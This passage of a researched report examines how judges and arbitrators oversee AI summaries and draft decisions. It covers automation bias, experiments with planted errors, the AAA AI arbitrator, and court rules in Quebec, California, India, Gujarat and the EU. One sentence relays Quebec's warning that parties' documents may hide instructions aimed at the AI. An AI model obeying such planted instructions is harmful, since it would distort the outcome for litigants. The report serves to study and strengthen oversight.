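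A well-prepared judge could have more attention for the person on the screen, unless the tribunal gives her more cases. Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency suggests that a busier judge would check less, but no study appears to have tested this with judges under pressure to hear more cases. Video does not always save time either, as slow interpretation in US immigration courts shows.

Judges may also use Copilot to check whether a decision has dealt with everything in the evidence and submissions. This could catch omissions, but only if the tool compares the decision with the original documents. If it uses its own earlier summary instead, the check will miss anything the summary left out, such as a medical report.

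### How recordings and captions could help

Recordings could make over-reliance less likely, because anyone with access can compare a summary with what people said. Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026) describes a trial at the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, in which more than 200 errors in human interpreting were found. Lawyers argued that the errors had distorted an Arabic-speaking witness's evidence, and the trial continued only after a second interpreter helped correct the transcripts. The case shows that a court can repair even a large number of errors if it has a record to check.

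AI can make it faster to check a summary of a hearing against the recording. Saadany and colleagues built a tool that links paragraphs of a UK Supreme Court judgment to the relevant moments in the hearing video. Gould (2025), in *Justice is being lost in translation*, reports that a legal expert took 15 hours to find ten links unaided but approved 220 in three hours with the tool. This comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because approving a suggested link is easier than finding one. Automation bias could also appear when someone approves more than one suggestion a minute. Still, a judge can check a summary better by clicking on a sentence and hearing the witness say it than by only rereading the summary.

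Like highlighting, links to the recording do little to reveal what a summary omits. The parties are more likely to notice omissions, so they would need access to both the summary and the recording.

Captions and translation can help people take part. A deaf litigant can follow a captioned hearing, and someone who doesn't speak the court's language can at least read translated forms. Stanford Law School describes research by Cristina Llop that found machine translation useful for forms, guides and court help centres, though she warns that accuracy in everyday language may not carry over to legal language. With captions, a judge may think less of a witness because of the software's mistakes, a risk that Kadoma and colleagues identified. A court could reduce this risk by showing captions only to the people who need them.

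### A trial that would test both together

Researchers could randomly assign judges to attend a hearing in person or by video and, separately, to receive an AI summary or no summary. Actors would perform each hearing once, with some judges in the room and others watching live on a screen, so that both groups saw the same testimony. All the judges would have the full case file.

The researchers would plant errors in some of the summaries, and each error would affect a finding with a known correct answer. *Beyond WER* (2026) sorts transcription errors into six types, including garbled names, misheard words, invented content and omissions, and the researchers could plant some of each. The results below are hypothetical and show the percentage of judges who get the finding wrong.

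| | No summary | Accurate summary | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| By video | 25% | 15% | 45% |

The faulty summary adds 10 percentage points of error in person (30 − 20) and 20 by video (45 − 25). The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(45 − 25) − (30 − 20) = 10 percentage points.

If video and the faulty summary had only their separate effects, the error rate with both would be 35%, which is the original 20% plus 5 points for video and 10 for the summary. The combined claim predicts the extra 10 points beyond that.

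Judges with video and a faulty summary have an error rate 25 points higher than judges with neither, but 15 of those points come from the separate effects of video and the summary, so this comparison would overstate how much the two interact. Comparing only judges using video, with and without the faulty summary, would show that they over-relied on it, but not whether video made this worse.

The results for accurate summaries help to explain the interaction. In the table, accurate summaries cut errors by 10 points on video but only 5 in person, so video judges gain more from good summaries and lose more from bad ones. This would suggest that they give summaries more weight in general. If accurate summaries helped both groups equally but faulty ones did more harm on video, a likelier explanation would be that video judges checked the summaries less. The researchers could measure checking directly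 by recording which pages of the file each judge opened.

The trial would need about 630 decisions in each of the four groups in the calculation, or roughly 2,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point interaction in the table. That is more than four times as many as it would need to detect the faulty summary's 10-point effect in person. But each judge could decide several cases, and the JudgeGPT trial recruited 1,559 judges.

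Working courts have already taken part in research on hearing formats. The National Center for State Courts' *How hearing mediums impact family law cases* describes how Utah's Third District Court worked with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab to study remote and in-person family hearings. But no court could ethically plant errors in the summary of a real person's case, so this part of the trial would need mock hearings.

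Judges who could ask their own questions in a mock hearing would no longer all see the same testimony, but an experiment in which they only watched could not detect any harm that video does to conversation. Researchers could run both versions. They could also give half the judges in every group a tight deadline, to test whether scheduling cases faster makes over-reliance on AI worse.

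## Ways to keep the adjudicator deciding, and the evidence for them

Courts are adopting AI tools and video hearings without waiting for tests of how the two interact. Whatever the law requires, they can add controls at each stage, from choosing the tool to checking closed files. Researchers have tested some of these controls on students and online volunteers, but have very little evidence from working judges. One of the most intuitive controls, asking the judge to decide before seeing the AI's answer, failed to protect final decisions in the most relevant experiment.

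### Giving the AI a narrow task

A court can keep an AI tool from framing the case by limiting it to questions whose answers a person can look up, such as whether a claimant filed in time. A request to summarise the dispute is much broader, because the tool has to select what matters.

An experiment outside law suggests that people are better at checking narrow answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions, then asked 2,784 online workers to check them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand definitions printed on the screen. The study used just ten tables, so one confusing table could account for much of that low figure. But if judges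 are similar, they will notice a wrong date far more often than a misapplied legal test.

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues at Stanford, describes the "Default Assistant", a court tool built around narrow questions. It is for reviewing claims by debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never responded. Fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt cases respond, so usually nobody points out what is wrong with the claim.

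The tool checks seven legal requirements, including whether the claim is within the four-year time limit and whether the documents show who has owned the debt. It marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" but does not draft a judgment, and court staff make the decision.

Human review without AI had not been working well. In a random sample of 100 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment. In another 100 cases, all won by the claimant, 37 needed corrected paperwork before judgment, four should have ended in a smaller award, and another four should not have reached judgment. Staff may have as little as four minutes per case.

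A narrow tool gives little help with cases that no checklist fits, which often take the longest. It also does not flag defects outside its seven requirements. Staff who get used to the list may stop looking for anything else, as the students in the flight simulator did when their monitoring aid gave no alert.

### Choosing the hearing and checking the sound

When the result depends on whether a witness is telling the truth, holding the hearing in person makes conversation easier, particularly through an interpreter, and a confused witness can more easily show that she needs a question repeated. These are better reasons to meet in person than the risk that the adjudicator misreads her through a screen. Meeting in person should reduce that risk, but the evidence for this control is weaker than its popularity suggests, since demeanour is a poor guide to truthfulness in a courtroom too.

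Attending in person means travel, delay and lost wages, and some people will not be able to come. An automatic rule requiring it could therefore harm the witnesses it is meant to protect. It seems fairer to give real weight to the preference of the person whose honesty is in dispute, since she has the most to lose from a bad choice of format.

The American Arbitration Association limits its AI arbitrator to cases decided on documents. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that this rules out disputes that depend on a witness's credibility. But parties sometimes discover late in a case that the outcome depends on who said what at a meeting, so a scheme like this needs a way to move those cases to an ordinary hearing.

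In a video hearing, a sound check can catch some errors before they enter the record. A clerk could ask the witness to say her name, a date and a sentence containing "not", then compare the transcript or interpretation with what she said. This would take a minute or two and would reveal a bad microphone, but not a mistranslation an hour later, so the court would still need to keep the recording. A second interpreter, as in the trial in Victoria, gives more protection but costs much more. The experiments on muffled testimony do not show that a quick check removes the effect of poor sound on how people judge a witness.

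### Letting the parties correct the summary

Parties are well placed to notice what an AI summary leaves out, because they know what they filed and have a reason to care. The AAA has built this check into its AI arbitrator.

The scheme applies to construction arbitrations begun after 3 November 2025, according to Gowling WLG, and both sides have to opt in. The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

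1. The claimant uploads exhibits and legal authorities, and the AI writes descriptions of them that the claimant can edit. The respondent then files its case, and replies may follow.
2. The system prepares a checklist for conflicts of interest. The AAA assigns a human arbitrator, whom the parties can accept or object to.
3. The AI summarises the case, including each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. Both parties check the summary and comment on it.
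4. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, edits the AI's account of the key issues and confirms the structure for its legal analysis.
5. The AI analyses the issues, the arbitrator gives feedback, and the AI drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

The third step is a good safeguard against omissions. Mayer Brown adds that parties often feel an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments, and checking the summary may reassure them. The check takes the parties some time and works less well for someone who cannot afford a lawyer to read the summary closely.

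After that, the parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. If the invented fraud case went through a system like this, the defendant could insist that the summary include his messages to the recruiter. The draft could still ignore them, and he would find out only when he received the final decision.

After that point, the arbitrator is the only check. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) makes her responsible for finding and correcting any mistakes. The published steps do not include recording her own view of the result before she sees the AI's analysis. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), says her task changes from deciding afresh to assessing a machine's reasoning. He wants arbitrators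 to edit the draft actively rather than endorse it passively, which is sensible but hard to enforce.

The AAA reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) gives the AAA's projection of 30 to 45 days for a case that would normally take 60 to 75. That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the reported time saving, so the projection looks optimistic. These figures measure speed and cost, not how often parties corrected a summary, how often arbitrators changed the result in a draft, or whether the awards were right.

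Those numbers will matter more as the scheme grows, and Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) says the AAA plans to extend it to other types of dispute later in 2026. Dechert also describes a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same AI reasoning to give one party a simulated decision, and suggests that parties use it to test their documents. A well-funded party could presumably test several versions of its argument and file the one that wins most often. AI judges already favour the better advocate, so this could increase that advantage, and the human arbitrator would have no obvious way of knowing it had happened.

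The Default Assistant and the AI arbitrator rely on different people to catch mistakes. The AI arbitrator proposes who should win, and two active parties can check the summary behind its proposal. The Default Assistant looks for reasons to refuse a claim that the court would otherwise probably grant. If it misses a defect, the absent defendant is likely to lose, as he probably would have without it. If it flags a defect that isn't there, a member of staff can check the page and dismiss the flag. A wrong draft award is more dangerous, because it gives the arbitrator a complete argument for the wrong result.

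### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Recording a provisional view is meant to prevent anchoring. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Their 150 participants in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated each case, correctly in the first two and wrongly in the third, where its rating contradicted the statements.

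Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, then chose whether to confirm or modify that rating. The others did these steps in the opposite order. In the case where the AI was wrong, the numbers who gave the right answer were:

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, AI's rating not on screen | 49 (66.2%) | 28 (36.8%) |
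| Confirming or modifying the AI's rating | 32 (43.2%) | 26 (34.2%) |

In the first row, people who had already seen wrong advice were much less likely to judge the case correctly, even when the advice was no longer on the screen. But the people who judged first had not yet seen any advice, so their 66% only measures how well people did alone.

As the second row shows, many of the people who had judged first changed a correct answer after seeing the wrong rating. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34%.

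A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Agudo and colleagues made the evidence more obvious, and the AI was still wrong in three of the cases. When participants confirmed or modified the AI's rating, only 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of those who had seen its rating first.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people chose ingredients to replace in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice did better and followed it less. In Green and Chen's experiment on pretrial risk, people were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's prediction and then answered again. Answering before seeing the advice may therefore help in some tasks, but a court should not assume that it will protect the final decision.

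None of these participants was a judge deciding a real case. A judge who has written a page of provisional reasons may hold to them more firmly than someone who has clicked "low". That would help when the AI is wrong but do harm when the judge is wrong. Writing provisional reasons also takes time, because the judge can only form a serious view by reading the file, which an AI summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

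A provisional view would still be useful as a record of what the judge would have decided alone, which courts normally lack. A reviewer can later find the cases where she changed her mind after seeing the AI's answer and check whether the change was right.

Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having the human decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any disagreement. This could be expensive. The Dane County judge disagreed with the risk score in 30% of the cases where she had not seen it, so a committee there would have had to review almost a third of the hearings.

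### Linking each statement to its source

Source links are meant to prevent invented or distorted statements. For each requirement, the Default Assistant retrieves the pages of the file that seem relevant, and a language model picks out the quotations and tables needed. The software then searches the original documents for each passage and discards any it cannot find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, using the passages that remain. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the page with the passage highlighted.

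This makes an invented quotation unlikely to go undetected. But the links, like JudgeGPT's footnotes, cannot help the reviewer find a page that the search missed.

Worledge and colleagues tested the tool on 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 real cases, with or without the tool, and had up to ten minutes per case. Students with the tool were 25.9% faster on the average requirement, and their accuracy was 4.9 percentage points higher. The table gives results for the five requirements with more than one defect. Its defect counts are the published detection rates multiplied by the number of defects.

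| Requirement | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy with tool | Defects caught without tool | Defects caught with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 91% | 18 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Amount requested matches the claim | 90% | 90% | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 14 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Ownership of the debt | 87% | 92% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

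Across all seven requirements, students without the tool caught 81 of 105 defects and students with it caught 87. Students with the tool gave about 74 more correct answers out of roughly 1,500. Only about six of those came from catching more defects, and nearly all the rest came from rejecting fewer valid claims.

The court has the opposite problem. It hardly ever rejects anything, so the students' results may be a poor guide to the tool's effect there. Worledge and colleagues think the benefit could be larger in court, where staff have less time and no explicit checklist. That is plausible, but busier staff might also click on fewer links.

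Students using the tool were right about the payment date 88% of the time, compared with 86% for the tool alone and 78% for students alone, so they must have corrected some of its mistakes. But they caught two fewer defects in the address and one fewer in the balance than students without the tool. These differences could easily be chance, though they are what one would expect if students sometimes relaxed when the tool raised no flag. The results do not separate the cases where the tool was wrong, so we cannot tell whether this happened.

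A four-hour session also cannot show what happens after months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent deployment.

### Showing the judge how the tool is biased

A court could also warn the judge about bias in the AI's recommendations while she is deciding. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans with no special expertise made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts.

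The charts did not clearly reduce reliance. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without them and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, and participants found the version with charts harder to use.

Daish and colleagues' main finding is that decisions became fairer. They measured the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with AI recommendations and 11.1 with the charts.

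However, participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, with half in each condition about Black candidates. Someone with no bias at all will usually show a gap when she makes only four decisions about each group, because one extra mistake moves her accuracy by 25 points. If everyone is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race, the average gap from chance alone is about

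0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n),

where n is the number of decisions about each group. This gives gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points for the three conditions, slightly larger than the ones Daish and colleagues found. Their result may therefore come entirely from the growing number of decisions. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but the calculation above gives good reason to repeat the experiment with the same number in each condition. Until then, it is not a good basis for putting such charts in front of judges.

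### Writing the reasons

The case for judges writing their own reasons is that a fluent AI draft may hide the weakness of a result. No study seems to have directly tested whether judges decide better when they write the reasons themselves, but Beck and colleagues offer indirect support.

In one experiment, all participants marked the AI's figures as right or wrong, and half also had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one wrong. This half corrected fewer figures and missed more real errors, but they also made fewer false corrections, so their overall accuracy was no lower. They scored 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

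The extra work therefore made people more likely to accept the AI's output, whether it was right or wrong. A drafting system could easily have the same effect if approving a draft takes one click and changing the result means rewriting several pages. This is a serious problem if wrongly accepting a draft does more damage than wrongly changing one, as it might in a criminal case. A judge who writes her own reasons does about the same work whichever side wins. A court that keeps using AI drafts could come closer to this balance by requiring a short written justification for accepting a draft as well as for departing from it.

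Encouraging people to try harder may not be enough. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a 75 pence bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. Such a small bonus is weak evidence about professional incentives. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, people with a favourable view of it missed more errors.

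Writing the reasons takes time, so a reasonable compromise is for the judge to write the findings on disputed facts and the reasons that decide the case, while software fills in the procedural history and standard legal passages. Training may encourage this division of work, since the targeted course in Pakistan moved judges towards using AI to improve their own text.

### Testing reviewers on closed files

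All these controls depend on a person noticing errors, and a court can measure how often its reviewers do. It could use files from closed cases, so that no real party would be at risk. Lawyers would agree on what the documents show, and the court would prepare an AI summary and draft for each file. It would then plant errors in some of the summaries and drafts, such as a wrong date or a missing medical report. Judges or staff would review the drafts under their normal time limits, without knowing which ones contained errors.

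Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors. Their catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. The exact 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The lower limit is the catch rate p at which reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or more errors:

P(12 or more caught out of 20, at rate p) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.36.

The upper limit, about 81%, is the rate at which reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 12 or fewer of the 20 planted errors. So the same result could come from reviewers who miss almost two-thirds of errors or from reviewers who miss fewer than one in five. If a new control raised the score to 16 out of 20, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The calculation assumes that each catch is independent, so the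 real uncertainty is greater if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses.

The court should report false statements and omissions separately. A score of 12 out of 20 could mean that reviewers caught nine of ten false statements but only three of ten omissions, and the total alone would not show that omissions were the more serious weakness. The test should also include drafts without errors, to count how often reviewers change something that was right. A comparison group working from the file without AI would show which mistakes people would have avoided on their own.

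In the Stanford project, three law students independently checked each debt case, and each spent an average of 14 minutes per case. At that rate, preparing 20 files for the test would take 14 hours of combined work, and a long asylum file would take far longer than a short debt claim.

An alternative is to count overrides, which software can do automatically, but an adjudicator can reject wrong advice and still reach the wrong answer. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 125 of the 150 participants (83%) did not adopt the AI's wrong rating when they had to confirm or modify it. Only 58 of those 125 chose the right one. The other 67 would also have looked vigilant in an override count, but they chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise between the evidence and the AI's rating.

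A low override count is just as hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended. These figures suggest over-reliance, but careful officials would also have agreed most of the time if RisCanvi rated most prisoners low-risk and was usually right about them. Override counts also exclude omissions, because when a summary leaves out a document, there is no recommendation to override.

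Override records can still help a court choose which decisions to review. If a judge has approved 500 drafts without changing any results, and the tool gets the result wrong in 2% of cases, she has probably issued about ten wrong decisions. But the court can only learn the tool's error rate by checking drafts against the case files.

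## What court rules and laws require of the human decision-maker

Court rules seldom require tests like these. Most forbid adjudicators from delegating their decisions to AI, require them to check its output, and hold them responsible for the result. The rules differ in how much AI assistance they allow before the decision, and few give the parties a way to find out about a breach.

### Bans on delegating the decision

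Quebec's courts have set unusually detailed limits on judges' use of generative AI. Their leaders signed joint guidelines, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, on 31 August 2026. A judge must not use generative AI if its purpose or effect is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate the reasons. She may consider using it for secondary tasks, such as arranging facts she has already identified in chronological order. She may also consider using it to produce a descriptive summary of testimony, as long as she checks all of the summary against the recording, the transcript or her own notes.

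Under the guidelines, AI may select material descriptively, by reporting who said what and in which order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is hard to maintain because a summary must omit something. Omitting the defendant's messages from a two-page summary of the fraud file amounts to judging them unimportant, even if every sentence in the summary is descriptive.

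Confidentiality restricts these uses much further. Judges should not give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or any identifiable data, and the courts advise against submitting recordings until they have evaluated a tool for that purpose. Documents from the parties also need checking because they may contain hidden instructions to the AI. A judge who followed all this advice could use AI to summarise few real files.

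Judges can use an optional checklist to check whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. They do not have to show the record to anyone. Deciding first did little to protect final decisions in Agudo's experiments.

Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's press release *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) announced guidelines for judges' use of generative AI. In it, the courts' leaders promised rigorous control and said that AI cannot do the judging, even in part. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that a judgment citing non-existent cases had made the guidelines more urgent. However, the guidelines are only recommendations, with no penalty for a judge who ignores them.

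California's rule, in *SB 574* (CalMatters, 2026), has more force but covers arbitrators, not judges. It became law on 30 September 2026 and should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual timetable. An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, or rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

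This could be a serious problem for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which analyses the issues and drafts an award before a human reviews it. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from the January version of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the system. The ban on delegation in the final law has essentially the same wording. The words "any part" make it difficult for the AAA to argue that its AI only proposes a decision and the arbitrator makes it.

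An arbitration provider might also challenge the law itself. Daily Journal's *California tests its authority to regulate AI use in arbitration* (2026) reports that a Senate analysis found few problems with the bill's rules for lawyers but questioned its rules for arbitrators. The Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state rules that single out arbitration for worse treatment, and a court would have to decide whether this law does that.

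In June 2026 a committee of the Supreme Court of India published draft national rules for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026) reports that the Chief Justice still called them a draft on 1 October. The rules would cover every court and tribunal, but the chief justice of each High Court would choose when they took effect in that court's area.

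According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), the draft regulations would forbid using AI to reach judgments, set sentences or decide whether a witness is credible. They would also bar any outcome reached by algorithmic decision-making "alone". The word "alone" could weaken the ban considerably, because a judge who signed an AI draft after a quick read could say that the algorithm had not decided alone.

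The draft also requires officers to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it. Surprisingly, the officer responsible may skip this step if she records her reasons in writing. She might have a good reason when the output is trivial, but the rule doesn't limit the exception to such cases, so a busy judge could apply it to a summary of the evidence.

Gujarat's High Court already has a stricter policy, which TaxGuru reproduces. Judges there may not use AI to write or substantially compose a judgment, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge". Few other rules are this clear that human review does not make such use acceptable. The policy also forbids AI summaries of testimony. Legal assistants must tell the judge when they have used AI, which might have prevented the failures in the New Jersey and Mississippi courts.

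Yet it lets AI generate an outline for a judgment, which the judge must then review and rewrite. An outline defines the issues, and the draft in the fraud case defined them wrongly. A judge could therefore write every sentence herself and still answer the question the AI had chosen. News Arena India reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court set a simpler rule, telling judges not to use tools such as ChatGPT for judgments or legal research.

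### Permission to use AI, with a duty to check

In *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025), Pakistan's Supreme Court accepted AI as an aid to research and drafting, but not as a substitute for a judge's own reasoning. It also called for national guidelines.

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body based in London, takes a similar approach in its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025). Arbitrators may use AI tools, but they should check the output independently and take responsibility for every part of the award. They should also avoid giving AI any task that could influence their decisions, including legal research and the interpretation of facts. This advice is close to a ban, since almost all useful research influences the result.

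The institute also warns arbitrators about "cognitive inertia", which resembles automation bias. A warning alone is a weak safeguard, since warnings did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight experiment.

UNESCO's final 2025 guidelines and advice from the National Center for State Courts also allow AI assistance if a human checks it and keeps control. Neither organisation can discipline a judge or set aside a ruling, so their advice matters mainly when a court copies it into its own rules.

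A duty to check AI output does not always specify what the judge must read. Gujarat's policy is explicit that anyone who relies on an AI summary of a document must read the original before acting on it. Reading the original would catch many omissions, but the summary would then save little time. The Quebec guidelines say that checking may cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency.

### The EU AI Act and automation bias

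The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. This category includes similar uses in arbitration and other forms of dispute resolution, but excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments.

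A tool can also fall outside the category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. A summary that leaves out a medical report may well change the result of an asylum case, so whether summarising a file counts as preparatory should depend on how judges use the summary as well as on what the supplier calls it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and disregard or override that output. Under Article 26, a court using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

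The duty therefore falls mainly on the supplier and partly on the court. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. A supplier might claim to have complied by adding a warning and an override button, even if judges kept missing the same omissions. The planted-error test would give much better evidence that oversight works, but the Act does not require it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, so courts will have used many such tools for years before then.

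Public chatbots leave a more lasting gap. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and makers of general chatbots do not usually offer them for deciding cases. A court that officially adopts such a chatbot to analyse cases can become subject to the supplier's duties. But a regulator is unlikely to find out if a judge pastes a case file into a chatbot on her own laptop.

### Whether a responsible human is enough

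Nearly all these rules require a human to remain responsible. In Quebec, a judge may not blame the tool for any error. Under India's draft, the officer who made an AI-assisted decision would be solely accountable for it and could not use an AI hallucination or the system's opacity as an excuse. California's legislators considered a similar clause for arbitrators but dropped it.

Ben Green, who worked with Chen on the early risk-score experiments, has made the best-known argument against relying on such requirements. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies then make a flawed tool look safe and let the agency that chose it and the company that sold it shift the blame to the person who used it.

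Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. A court would therefore have to test judges with the tool before buying it, whereas most current rules rely on judges to be careful once the tool is in use.

The evidence on risk scores does not fully support Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. The Dane County judge rejected almost a quarter of the recommendations she saw, and some of the judges in Angelova's study outperformed the algorithm. His point about legitimacy has stronger support, because experiments by Chen and colleagues found that even minimal human review made decisions seem fairer.

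Defenders of the requirement can reply that it gives the parties someone to challenge. If a judge could blame software for an invented precedent, the losing party might have to pursue a company that owed her nothing and would not explain its product. The Andhra Pradesh case shows the value of personal responsibility. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that India's Supreme Court called reliance on fabricated precedents "misconduct" rather than an ordinary error of decision-making.

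This reply is convincing when a party can see the error, but much weaker when nobody notices it. Suppose a court uses a summary tool in 5,000 cases, and in 100 of them (2%) the tool leaves out a decisive document and the judge misses the omission. If one losing party in ten notices and half of those appeal, appeal judges will have a chance to correct only five of the decisions. The other 95 will stand, even though a judge is responsible for each of them.

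Whoever can fix the tool also has to be responsible for it. If the software regularly drops medical reports, a judge can correct her own decision, but only the supplier or the court administration can prevent the same error in other cases. India's draft would make suppliers accountable to the court for a system's accuracy throughout its life, and it provides for audits and a database of AI incidents. These measures usefully supplement personal responsibility because an auditor does not have to wait for a party to complain.

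### What the parties learn

Parties can rarely complain about an AI summary or draft if they do not know it exists. Courts have generally asked lawyers to disclose more about their use of AI than the courts themselves disclose. SB 574 requires California's lawyers to tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document they submit. An earlier version of the bill would also have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Legislators removed that duty and told the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on AI.

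Canada has a similar imbalance. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* counts 21 courts with AI guidelines for lawyers and litigants, but only three courts said they had rules for law clerks. In England and Wales, the official guidance on AI says judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment.

Judges have some good reasons to disclose less than lawyers do. A judge does not publish her clerk's memo, and confidentiality lets her test an idea and abandon it. If she had to report every use of a spell checker or search engine, losing parties might bring pointless appeals. These reasons apply less well when she read a summary instead of the file, because the parties may be the only people who can tell that something is missing.

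The existing duties mostly concern information from outside the record. An arbitrator in California who wants to rely on a chatbot's answer about how fraud rings usually recruit people must tell the parties first. Quebec's guidelines similarly advise judges against using AI to find outside information that could affect a decision if the parties have not had a chance to debate it. But an AI summary of the exhibits adds nothing from outside the record, so neither requires the adjudicator to show it to the parties. A defendant might therefore never learn that a summary had omitted his messages, even though he could contest the chatbot's answer about fraud rings.

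Other rules could lead to more disclosure. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using AI, and not to use it if the parties disagree about its use. The EU AI Act gives a person affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. A person could use that right to learn that a court had used a summary tool, but an explanation given after the judgment comes too late for the person to correct the summary.

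### Who could detect a breach

A rule that nobody can enforce does little to restrain a careless judge, though it may still guide a conscientious one. The table compares the main rules by who might notice a breach and what could happen next.

| Rule | Legal force | Who might notice a breach | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Recommendations | Usually only the judge and her staff | Appeal against the decision, or a complaint about the judge |
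| California's SB 574 | Law, for arbitrators only | A party who finds signs of AI in the award | A request to a court to set the award aside |
| India's draft regulations | Not yet in force | Auditors, staff or parties | Appeal, a grievance procedure or changes to the tool |
| Gujarat policy | Binding on judges and court staff | Supervisors, colleagues or parties | Disciplinary action and appeal |
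| Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline | Voluntary unless the parties or the arbitrator adopt it | Parties, if the arbitrator consults them | A challenge under local arbitration law |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties apply from December 2027 | Regulators, courts or affected people | Complaints, orders to fix the system and fines |

Gujarat has one of the toughest penalties. LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* reports that any violation counts as misconduct and can lead to disciplinary proceedings. But a severe penalty may encourage judges to hide their use of AI, particularly if a ban leaves them with the same caseload. The court would then be less likely to learn which tools cause errors.

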